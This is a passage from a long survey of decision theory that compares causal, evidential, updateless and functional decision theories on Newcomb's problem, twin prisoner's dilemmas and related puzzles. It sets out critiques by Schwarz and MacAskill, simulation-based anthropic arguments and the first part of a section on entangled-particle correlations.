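The predictor in Newcomb's problem differs from the twin because it based its forecast on the player's policy, so the forecast was an effect of that policy. A predictor that instead ran a copy of her source code would be in the twin's position. The code would cause both her policy and the forecast, so an intervention on her policy would leave the forecast unchanged. Updateless CDT would then recommend taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor was. Whether updateless CDT recommends one-boxing therefore depends on how the predictor obtained its information, just as Spohn's verdict depends on whether the predictor detected the player's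 intention or something that caused it.

A causal theorist who treats the shared code as what the agent sets faces two problems. Neither twin can reach the original program, although a programmer could rewrite it before either machine ran it, and intervening on it would mean intervening on both twins. MacDermott and colleagues therefore keep the agent's policy as the variable and change what it means to intervene on it. In their logical-causal graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to her twin's, because setting the policy means changing what the code compiles to in every case. The twin is then downstream of the policy, as the predictor was, so the agent cooperates.

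FDT arrives at cooperation this way, but the kind of trial that could support updateless CDT would not support FDT's reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of such an intervention, and that doing so would require something like a formal theory of logical causation. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute until such a theory exists, because it needs only observed correlations between policies and outcomes. It agrees with FDT on all three problems in their table. They expect the two to disagree only about cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

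## Functional decision theory and logical dependence

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent in the twin case treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, much as a calculator's display is the output of addition. Her machine and her twin's both compute this function. She should choose the output that leads to the best outcome, assuming that anything that computes the function or accurately predicts it will produce the same output. The two choices are logically dependent because both depend on the output of one computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence".

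The idea developed largely outside academic philosophy. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 post on the forum Less Wrong, and Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) identifies two ideas in Dai's theory. The first is that the agent chooses a whole policy, as David Gauthier had advocated in 1994. The second is that she evaluates each option by supposing that her algorithm, and not just her body, produces it. The paper credits the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to Spohn.

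### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares state CDT and FDT side by side:

- **CDT(P, G, x)** = the act a that maximises E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]
- **FDT(P, G, x)** = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and E[V | …] is the expected value of the outcome. FDT requires the graph to show logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. The underlined expression names a variable in the agent's model. The variable stands for the output of the procedure she is now carrying out, so she need not know its value until she finishes. This self-reference is harmless because a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

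The formulas differ in which node the agent intervenes on and in how she uses an observation. Under CDT she conditions on it, while under FDT she uses it to select a node, since her function has a separate output for each observation. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a player who sees the million under FDT sets the node for "what I do on seeing a full box". When she supposes that this output is "take both", she also supposes that the predictor foresaw it and left the box empty. She therefore compares getting the million with probably facing an empty box, and takes one box. This formula selects a single act, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy, like the formula MacDermott and colleagues give for FDT.

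To apply FDT to the twins, suppose that both machines run it with the same model of the situation, and that stray voltages still override 1% of choices at random. An arrow runs from the node for the function's output to each twin's act. With the payoffs used throughout, the calculation is:

1. If the output is "cooperate", each machine cooperates with probability 0.995. The agent's expected payoff is 0.990025 × 3 + 0.004975 × 5 + 0.000025 × 1 = 2.99.
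2. If the output is "defect", each machine defects with probability 0.995. Her expected payoff is 0.990025 × 1 + 0.004975 × 5 + 0.000025 × 3 = 1.01.

She cooperates. In the smoking lesion problem no arrow leads from her function to the cancer, so she smokes.

Setting the function's output gives the same payoffs as setting the twins' shared source code. But a programmer could change the code before the machines started, whereas nobody could make a given function return something other than what it returns.

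### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT is no better off, because it also evaluates impossible interventions. Their main evidence is the Death in Damascus problem, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) also use to argue for FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death tells a traveller in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The traveller values his life at $1,000 and can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday, Death perfectly predicted which city the traveller would choose, and will be waiting there.

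Let s be the traveller's credence that he will stay, and so also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT, his options are worth:

- Stay: 1,000 × (1 − s)
- Flee: 1,000 × s − 1

If the traveller is 90% sure he will stay, then under CDT staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. He leans towards fleeing, but this makes him more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. On James Joyce's version of CDT, he adjusts his credence until he is 50.05% sure he will stay. Each act is then worth $499.50, and he may do either. Yet he knows that he will die whichever city he chooses. Under FDT, Death's prediction varies with the output of the traveller's decision function, so staying is worth nothing and fleeing loses $1, and he therefore stays.

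Arif Ahmed devised another test. Someone offers to sell the traveller a truly random coin, which even Death cannot predict, for $1. If he lets the coin choose the city, he has a real 50% chance of survival, worth $500, and a 50% chance of paying the $1 fare. Using the coin is therefore worth $499.50, or $498.50 after he pays for it. A causal theorist at Joyce's equilibrium already values staying at $499.50, so he refuses the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares, who tell the story with larger sums, find this wildly irrational.

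They trace the error to the traveller imagining that his body goes to the other city while his decision function, and hence Death's prediction, stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336.

Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He denies that CDT has this consequence. He says that when we ask what would happen if a Newcomb player took one box, we consider a scenario in which her decision process leads her to take one box. The theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms never require her to suppose anything logically impossible.

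Schwarz is right about the logic. In a world where the traveller's brain works slightly differently, he goes to Aleppo and Death has made a mistake. The traveller is certain that this world is not actual, but it contains no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a deterministic agent can perform only one act, so any theory must have her imagine something that cannot happen. However, the act she imagines under CDT is impossible only given the actual past and the laws of nature, while the output she imagines under FDT is impossible in every world.

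### Suppositions contrary to logic

Lewis evaluated a counterfactual by looking at the closest possible world where its "if" clause is true. If the twins' function returns "cooperate", there is no possible world where it returns "defect" on the same inputs. On Lewis's account, every counterfactual that begins "if the function returned 'defect'" is therefore trivially true, whether it ends "my twin would defect" or "my twin would cooperate". The agent cannot use these counterfactuals to compare her options.

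Schwarz finds the same problem in mathematical practice. To prove that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows, however absurd. FDT agents who reason this way must accept that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

He adds two other worries. First, an agent who supposes that her function returns the wrong output, while still believing elementary arithmetic, has beliefs that violate the laws of probability, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's that assumes those laws. Second, it is unclear whether supposing a different output in this problem also changes what the function returns in other problems. If it does, the agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

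In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that anything useful would remain if a mathematical fact were different. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he imagines the closest world where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336 as one without atoms or electrons.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they think the problem is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be contradictory. An agent who is still deliberating similarly does not yet know what her function returns. The comparison is weaker for an agent who does know. Yudkowsky and Soares want a Newcomb player who is almost certain that she will one-box to be able to suppose that her function returns "two-box"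 and conclude that the opaque box would then be empty, but a mathematician who has proved a theorem has no similar use for its negation.

Schwarz asks why the agent should not just suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects. This is an ordinary possibility, and supposing it would be enough to handle a predictor who has studied her. But it doesn't settle what a twin in another room would do, since the twin could be a different kind of agent. If she also supposes that every system like hers would be different, she again needs to know which systems those are. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a variant of FDT in which the agent imagines using a different function. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would also have to imagine that all her predictors expect her to use that function.

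### Attempts at an exact theory

The formula takes the graph as given, so one approach is to find a method for drawing it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the method would have to identify the algorithms that physical systems run from a description of the world in terms of molecules. It would also have to recognise a copy of the agent's algorithm even if someone had disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language, and determine how changing one algorithm affects similar ones. They know of no method that does this.

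Another approach replaces the graph with mathematical proof. For twins whose machines never err, it works as follows:

1. List the agent's possible payoffs from best to worst: 5, 3, 1 and 0.
2. For each payoff in turn, search for a proof that if the agent's program returns a certain act, she gets that payoff. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.
3. Return the first act for which such a proof exists.

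The search finds no proof that any act leads to a payoff of 5, because identical programs cannot return different acts. It does find a proof that cooperating leads to a payoff of 3, so the program cooperates. The program's input does not have to state that it has a twin, because the proof derives this from a description of the environment.

The weakness is that in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose we use this method to judge a program that always returns "low", when "high" would pay most. We can prove in arithmetic that the program does not return "medium". We can therefore prove that if it returned "medium", the best payoff would follow, so the method may rank "medium" first.

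The error cannot arise when the program evaluates itself, if arithmetic is consistent. If the program found a proof that it would not perform some act, it could also prove that this act led to the best payoff. It would then perform the act and contradict the first proof. But the method still needs an unlimited search for proofs. It also fails in uncertain environments, where even a single stray voltage can leave an act with no provable payoff.

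In a third approach, the agent assigns probabilities to her function's possible outputs and then conditions on each one. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such an evidential version of FDT, but say nobody has defined the conditional probabilities when it is logically false that the function returns the given output. Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories, discusses logical induction as a partial remedy in his comments on MacAskill's critique. This method assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Demski says conditioning on such statements gives an approach closer in spirit to EDT, and that it matches FDT in some problems but not in general.

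Demski regards the missing account as a serious problem, but thinks that other theories also face it. For instance, an agent following EDT may be able to prove what she will do, which gives her other acts probability zero. He also argued that CDT needs logical counterfactuals because physics is mathematics, but withdrew that argument after a commenter replied that physical systems have their own well-defined causal counterfactuals.

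### Why an experiment does not help

Causal theorists also need a graph, but they can test theirs by experiment. To find out whether one twin machine's act affects the other's, an experimenter can force the first to cooperate and watch the second. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody has such a test for logical interventions.

An experimenter can change which function a machine computes, but not what a given function returns. If she rewrites the program in one of two identical machines, they are no longer copies. If she rewrites it in both, she learns how two copies of the new program fare, but she has already decided that both machines should change. That decision is easy for a twin. For a predictor who used a rough model of the agent, or a stranger who reasons in a similar way, she would be assuming the answer, because the experiment was supposed to reveal whether they should change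 along with the agent.

Demski suggests that the right links might nevertheless be easy to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would see the two choices match every time. The robot might more easily infer that it controls the simulation than discover that the two run on separate computers. But he concedes that a graph learned this way would be an "unprincipled accident". The robot would have found a reliable correlation, which an evidential theorist could use without calling it logical.

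### Which function does a machine compute?

Even with a theory of logical counterfactuals, the agent would need to know which physical systems compute her function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines two calculators that are alike except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't and omits it whenever the first shows one. They compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning in that country and different functions if it has the same meaning, but nothing inside the machines determines which is the case.

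One commenter replies that the calculators are equivalent for any practical purpose, because a simple rule translates one display into the other. The same is true of a twin whose screen shows "0" for "cooperate". The agent only needs to know that the twin's act varies with the output of her function, whatever symbols the twin uses.

That reply works for simple translations, but MacAskill's argument extends to complicated ones. On most accounts of computation, a physical process computes a function if some mapping links its states to the steps of the computation, and there are very many mappings. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of them, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of computation must rule this out. He thinks philosophers need such an account anyway, since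 he believes whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations occur in it.

MacAskill also notes that a predictor can be accurate without computing anything like the player's decision function. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might know only where the player comes from. On a natural reading of FDT, the prediction then does not depend on her decision function, so she should take both boxes. Yet the usual intuition in favour of one-boxing does not seem to depend on how the predictor works.

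Several commenters accept the verdict because the player cannot change her nationality by leaving $1,000 behind. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that FDT captures the usual argument for one-boxing. That argument is that one-boxers end up rich, which is equally true of the Scots.

Predictors range from one who knows only the player's nationality to one who simulates her thoughts. MacAskill describes a series of cases in which the process that fills the box gradually becomes more like a reasoning predictor. He argues that at some point a tiny physical change must make FDT switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. Defenders reply that every decision theory has such switches. For example, a traveller's choice between two hotels changes abruptly when the price of one slowly rises above that of the other.

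However, the hotels are almost equally good at the point where the traveller switches. If logical dependence is either present or absent, the value of one-boxing jumps by nearly a million dollars at the switch. So the comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees, and then FDT needs a way to measure it.

### Accepting a certain loss

MacAskill's best-known objection concerns an agent who knows exactly what will happen if she takes each option. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It left a note saying that it had predicted this. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her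 choice will never affect how others treat her.

Assume the simulated agent read the same note. The agent loses $100 if the function returns "right". If it returns "left", she loses nothing in almost every case, because the predictor almost always leaves the left box empty. By FDT she should therefore choose the left box, even though she can see the bomb in it, unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars ($100 times a trillion trillion). MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the result of each act should choose the act with the best result.

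Demski answers that the left box is the better choice given the probabilities stipulated in the problem. An agent disposed to choose it saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and he compares the agent in the exceptional case to a gambler who loses an excellent bet. Another commenter, who edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, compares her to a passenger whose plane crashes. But the gambler and the passenger choose before they know the result, while she chooses afterwards. The comparisons support choosing the left box only if she should still choose as she would have chosen earlier, which MacAskill denies.

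A better reply is that people don't always accept Guaranteed Payoffs. In a problem adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. When he arrives, he is certain that paying will cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people think he should pay. But some of them may think so because he owes the driver gratitude or honesty, and the agent facing the bomb doesn't owe these to anyone.

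In a less exotic case from Schwarz, a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin the agent unless she pays $1. The agent knows she will never face a similar situation again. According to FDT, she should refuse, because agents who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since she can no longer avoid the threat. He grants, however, that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

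Another of his cases concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. According to FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable. The father is like a twin who chose a generation earlier. His choice is in the past, but so is a predictor's forecast in other cases, and an FDT agent who treats the forecast as depending on her choice cannot exclude the father's choice merely because it is past.

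Schwarz also suggests getting cooperation without FDT by changing what the agent wants. If each twin values the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is worth 6 when the other cooperates and 5 when she defects, while defecting is worth 5 and 2 respectively. Cooperation dominates, so a causal theorist can recommend it. This may be enough for someone designing agents, but it doesn't answer the original question of what a twin who cares only about her own payoff should do.

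### Related but different procedures

Exact copies are rare. Levinstein and Soares write that the twin runs "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm, and acknowledge that a full statement of FDT requires a notion of similarity between algorithms. The formula already gives an answer for one kind of imperfect twin. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The agent should cooperate whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

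This opponent's procedure refers directly to the agent's. Two people who learned to reason from similar books, or two programs that use different approximations, are a harder case. Read literally, the formula treats them as unrelated. It sets the node for FDT's output given one particular set of beliefs and one particular graph, so an FDT agent with slightly different beliefs has a different node. In Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the smoking lesion, for example, the agent may have either of two decision functions, which differ only in how much she enjoys smoking. When she supposes a different output for one function, the probability that the other returns "smoke" does not change.

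One solution is for the agent to be unsure whether the other player computes her function, and to suppose that if he doesn't, he is equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever she does. Her credence r that he computes it then replaces the probability of the matching hypothesis in Lewis's formula, on which the twin's choice would match hers whatever she did. As before, she should cooperate if r is above 3/7.

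She cannot infer r from how often the two players agree. If each cooperates 90% of the time for unrelated reasons, they still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

It is also unclear what r means for people, who do not know which function they compute. MacAskill notes that he follows rough rules of thumb and could not run CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment. The same person may also answer the same problem differently on different days. If we describe her as a single function that takes her mood and memories as inputs, almost nobody else computes that function on the same inputs. Under a looser description, many more others do, and FDT has no rule for choosing between the descriptions.

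### A rival to CDT or a version of it?

MacDermott and colleagues present FDT as CDT modified so that the agent chooses a rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causation. Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT a cousin of CDT and regard causal dependence as a special case of logical dependence. Levinstein and Soares similarly argue, in Lewis's terms, that CDT's dependency hypotheses are too impoverished.

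In the twin case, this is a fair description, because the agent makes no observation and FDT gives the same result as Lewis's formula once she accepts the matching hypothesis. Schwarz points out that the formula as Gibbard and Harper stated it needs only a probability for what would happen if she performed the act. If FDT only adds a view about which counterfactuals are true, it is a special case of their theory. The name "causal" would then be misleading, since nobody thinks that one twin's choice causes the other's in the ordinary sense. Putting the function's output above both choices in the graph at least avoids a problem in Price's account, because there is no arrow between the twins and the graph has no cycle.

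The description fails when an observation matters. In the $1 blackmail case, FDT values refusal mostly for what happens in situations where no threat arrives, and so where the agent never refuses anything. Schwarz notes that no counterfactual about the act of refusing could justify this, because if the agent refused, she would be refusing. This part of FDT assesses a rule for responding to threats. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes treating such advice as cooperation with one's past self, which would take it out of decision theory. MacAskill would use CDT to assess both what to do and what kind of person to be, and let the answers differ, so defecting could be the right act even if it were best to be a person who cooperates.

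The two changes are separable, and the cases of certain loss all depend on the agent setting aside what she has observed. Updateful FDT keeps the logical graph but takes observations into account. An agent who follows it still cooperates with her twin. She also pays the $1, takes the right-hand box when she sees the bomb, and has no children if they would make her miserable, because she already knows that she exists. A causal theorist could therefore accept logical dependence without those losses. She would still need an account of what would follow if a function returned a different output from its actual one, and a way to tell which other agents compute that function.

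## Not knowing which copy you are

An agent can also take one box under ordinary CDT, with no appeal to logical dependence, if she is unsure whether she is the real player or a simulation. Suppose the predictor forecasts her choice by running a detailed computer simulation of her thoughts. The simulated player seems to see the same two boxes, has the same memories and reasons in the same way, so the agent can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she chooses before the predictor fills the opaque box, and her choice causes the predictor to put in the million or leave the box empty.

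The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers himself a one-boxer, and writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. He points out that a player could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. A predictor that reliably predicted such choices would need a model of her so detailed that it amounted to another copy of her.

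### What the simulated player can cause

Suppose the agent's credence that she is the simulation is 0.5. Suppose also that, whichever player she is, she wants the real player to win as much as possible. Taking one box instead of two then has these effects:

- If she is the real player, it costs the real player $1,000.
- If she is the simulation, it gains the real player $1,000,000.

The expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better only if she is the real player. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is far below 0.5.

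Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is about twice as large when the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal explains that an EDT agent also counts her choice as evidence that the other player chooses the same way.

In the comments on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that defends the argument, one reader objects that it relies on backward causation. The author replies by setting out the order of events:

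1. The predictor scans the real player.
2. It runs the simulation, and the simulated player chooses.
3. It fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
4. The real player chooses.

Each choice affects only what comes later. The agent just doesn't know whether she is at step 2 or step 4. Another commenter compares her to someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or great-grandchild. This kind of uncertainty is not a problem for CDT.

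The argument also applies when the agent has already seen something that seems to count against one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a player who sees the million may be a simulated player looking at a simulated million. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* concludes that she should take one box even if she is fairly unlikely to be simulated, because doing so could multiply the final payoff by a thousand. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who sees the coin land tails may be a simulation that the predictor is running because the real coin landed heads. If the agent gives that possibility a credence of 0.5 and the prize is $1,000,000, paying the $100 has an expected gain of $499,950.

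### What the argument assumes

The simulation has to be conscious, or the agent could infer from her own experience that she is the real player. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that works the way a person's mind works has the same experiences. Someone who thinks a simulation would experience nothing can be sure she isn't one, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes.

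The simulated player must also care about what happens to the real player. She will probably cease to exist as soon as the predictor has its answer, so if she cares only about herself, her choice makes no difference to her. An agent who doesn't know which player she is should then choose as if she were the real one, which under CDT means taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference to the real player is coherent. He argues that because people change from minute to minute, someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate of herself would have no reason to care about her future self. But many people think they have a special reason to care about their own future that does not extend to duplicates, and decision theorists normally take an agent's desires as given.

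Finally, the agent has to assign the right credence to being the simulation. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, mostly because they disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

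In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a version of Newcomb's problem that raises the same question. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Its forecasts are therefore right 75% of the time. A halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and splits this equally between being the real player and being the simulation, so her credence that she is the simulation is 1/4. For a thirder, that credence is 1/3.

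With the usual prizes both should take one box, but they can disagree when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. Before the game, a policy of one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and a policy of two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. During the game, the agent calculates as follows under CDT:

| | Credence that she is the simulation | Expected gain from one-boxing |
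|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/4 | 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = about $66,700 |

Only the thirder follows the policy that was better in advance. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that, in any game where the total payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each waking, a thirder who follows CDT maximises the payoff she could have expected in advance. A halfer may fail to, because she gives too little weight to coin outcomes that lead to many wakings.

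### Near-perfect predictors and realistic ones

Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate its players. A less accurate one could sort people into categories and record how people in each category usually choose. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families, where a predictor might be right 80% of the time just from knowing what people eat, which church they attend or how well they bowl. Finer categories would improve the forecasts, but some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right about such people 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to follow their thoughts in detail.

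On this view, the correct choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor. If it is nearly perfect, the player may be its simulation, and under CDT she should take one box. If it is only fairly good and bases its predictions on categories, she is certainly the real player and should take both. Under EDT she should take one box in either case. Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing with a nearly perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT, since CDT gives the same answer.

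He defends two-boxing in the realistic case with an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every player's opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise fills none. Suppose a player learns that either 80% or 20% of the population are one-boxers, thinks these equally likely, and regards herself as typical. Given that she takes one box, the probability that her opaque box is full is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, so by EDT she should take one box. Yet every player finds the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

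Neal's claim about near-perfect prediction is convincing for players who choose on a whim. It is less convincing for a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for decades, because anyone could predict that choice. Neal's reply uses the example of a philosophy student whose predictor asked only what she studies. If she knows how philosophy students usually choose, she can work out what is in the box before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so she does not face a real Newcomb problem.

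He also assumes that the player knows how the predictor works. If she doesn't, even a slight suspicion that it simulates its players could change her choice. A halfer who thinks this 0.2% likely has a credence of 0.1% that she is the simulation, which is just enough to favour one-boxing. Two-boxing in realistic cases therefore requires her to be almost certain that no simulation is involved. That is reasonable today, because nobody can simulate a human brain in enough detail, quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would make the same choices often enough. A player who did suspect that she was a simulation might also suspect that there was no real player and no money, a possibility Neal sets aside.

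If the predictor runs several simulations, the best policy can involve chance. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The real player does best if she and all the simulations independently take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. A simulation that takes both boxes rarely changes the majority, while the real player occasionally collects the extra $1,000. The expected gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it shows that the real player and her simulations are separate agents who can benefit from choosing differently.

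### Dependants and the policy that is best in advance

Many problems of this kind do not involve a simulation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could reason as if there were one, and whether CDT would then always permit the policy that is best in advance. They judge which policy is best in advance by conditioning on the agent's policy, as an evidential theorist would.

A "dependant" is a part of the world whose policy, from the agent's point of view, depends on hers. It may be a predictor, a twin or the agent herself. A policy assigns a probability to each available act. A dependence function gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. An exact copy always has the same policy as the agent. If she takes one box with probability p, a 75% accurate predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p.

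Under their version of CDT, a policy is acceptable if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else. They prove similar theorems for three ways of assigning credence:

- **Exact simulations.** Some dependence functions could arise from sampling the agent's act a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results. She can treat each sample as a simulation of herself and divide her credence as a thirder would.
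- **Local simulations.** If the function is smooth enough to have a derivative, she can use simulations that correctly represent only small changes to her policy.
- **No simulations.** For the same smooth functions, she can skip the simulations and give each dependant a weight that reflects how it responds to small changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues call this "generalised generalised thirding".

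In all three cases, CDT accepts a policy exactly when the payoff expected in advance has no upward slope from that policy towards any act. The best policy always meets this condition, but so can a policy at a lower peak, or one at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between the twins Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Dorothea cooperates. Theodora's chance of cooperating each time rises with Dorothea's, but she is more indecisive. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of Dorothea, which makes six simulations and one real Dorothea. Her credence that she is a simulation is therefore 6/7. The results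 are:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff in advance | Does CDT accept the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. CDT also permits always defecting, and even cooperating with a probability of 0.36, which is the worst policy. The theorems therefore show that an agent can follow the best policy without violating CDT, but not that an agent who follows CDT will choose it.

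The results do not extend to dependants whose policies change abruptly when the agent's policy changes slightly. For one problem with such a dependant, Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy acceptable. They count a rule as reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treats the agent's act as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise.

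The theorems also require the agent and her dependants to randomise independently. Suppose she can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in a box the simulation did not take. If she and the simulation always make the same choice, any box she buys will be empty, so her best policy is to decline. But whatever she expects the simulation to do, under CDT she should buy the box it is less likely to take.

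The credences in generalised generalised thirding also don't seem like ordinary beliefs about who one is. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the definition, and an agent would choose a set because it makes a good policy acceptable, not because she has evidence that she is the predictor or her twin.

### Twins who know which is which

The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder for this approach than Newcomb's problem. Suppose two computers, light-years apart, run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. Their choices must match, but no signal can pass between them before both have chosen. Each copy cares only about its own payoff, so under CDT each still defects.

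The agent's doubt about which copy she is does not change this. With the payoffs from the earlier sections, cooperating lowers her own payoff by at least 1, whether she is the left copy or the right. She cares about herself, whichever copy she is, so she loses by cooperating in both cases. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated player could cause a million dollars to reach someone whom both players wanted to benefit, but the twins have no such person in common.

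The result would be different if both copies wanted the left copy to do well. An agent who thought herself equally likely to be either copy, and expected the other to cooperate, would value cooperating 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 more than defecting. Dorothea's calculation works this way, because she wants Dorothea to do well even when she supposes she is part of Theodora's reasoning. But this assumption changes what the right copy wants, and the calculation still requires the agent not to know which copy she is.

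Now suppose one twin has red shoes and the other has blue, and each knows her own colour. The difference need not change their reasoning, so their choices may still almost always match. The twin in red is certain that she is not the twin in blue, and nothing she does affects the other's choice. She should therefore defect under CDT, as Neal thinks players should in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

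This difficulty is one reason Cooper and colleagues let an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from her own. The twin in red would then have to reason as if she might be the twin in blue, even while looking at her own red shoes. This would be less strange if the twins predicted each other by simulation, because the other twin's mind might then contain a simulation of her, red shoes included. But twins can make matching choices without thinking about each other at all. People who believe that the twin in red should cooperate even in that case cannot base their view on doubt about who she is.

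## Entangled particles and correlation without a common cause

The twins' choices match because both machines run the same source code, so a causal theorist can attribute the match to a common cause that neither twin controls. Physicists have found correlations between distant events that no ordinary common cause explains. A few authors have designed bets on these events and argue that an agent who follows CDT would lose them in a real laboratory.

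### What entangled particles do

A source can emit two particles in an entangled state, which is a joint quantum state that links the results of measuring one to the results of measuring the other. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe a set-up in which each particle flies to its own device. Each device has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no":

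- When both switches are on the same setting, the answers always match.
- When the switches are on different settings, the answers match 25% of the time.
- Each device, considered alone, displays "yes" half the time on every setting.

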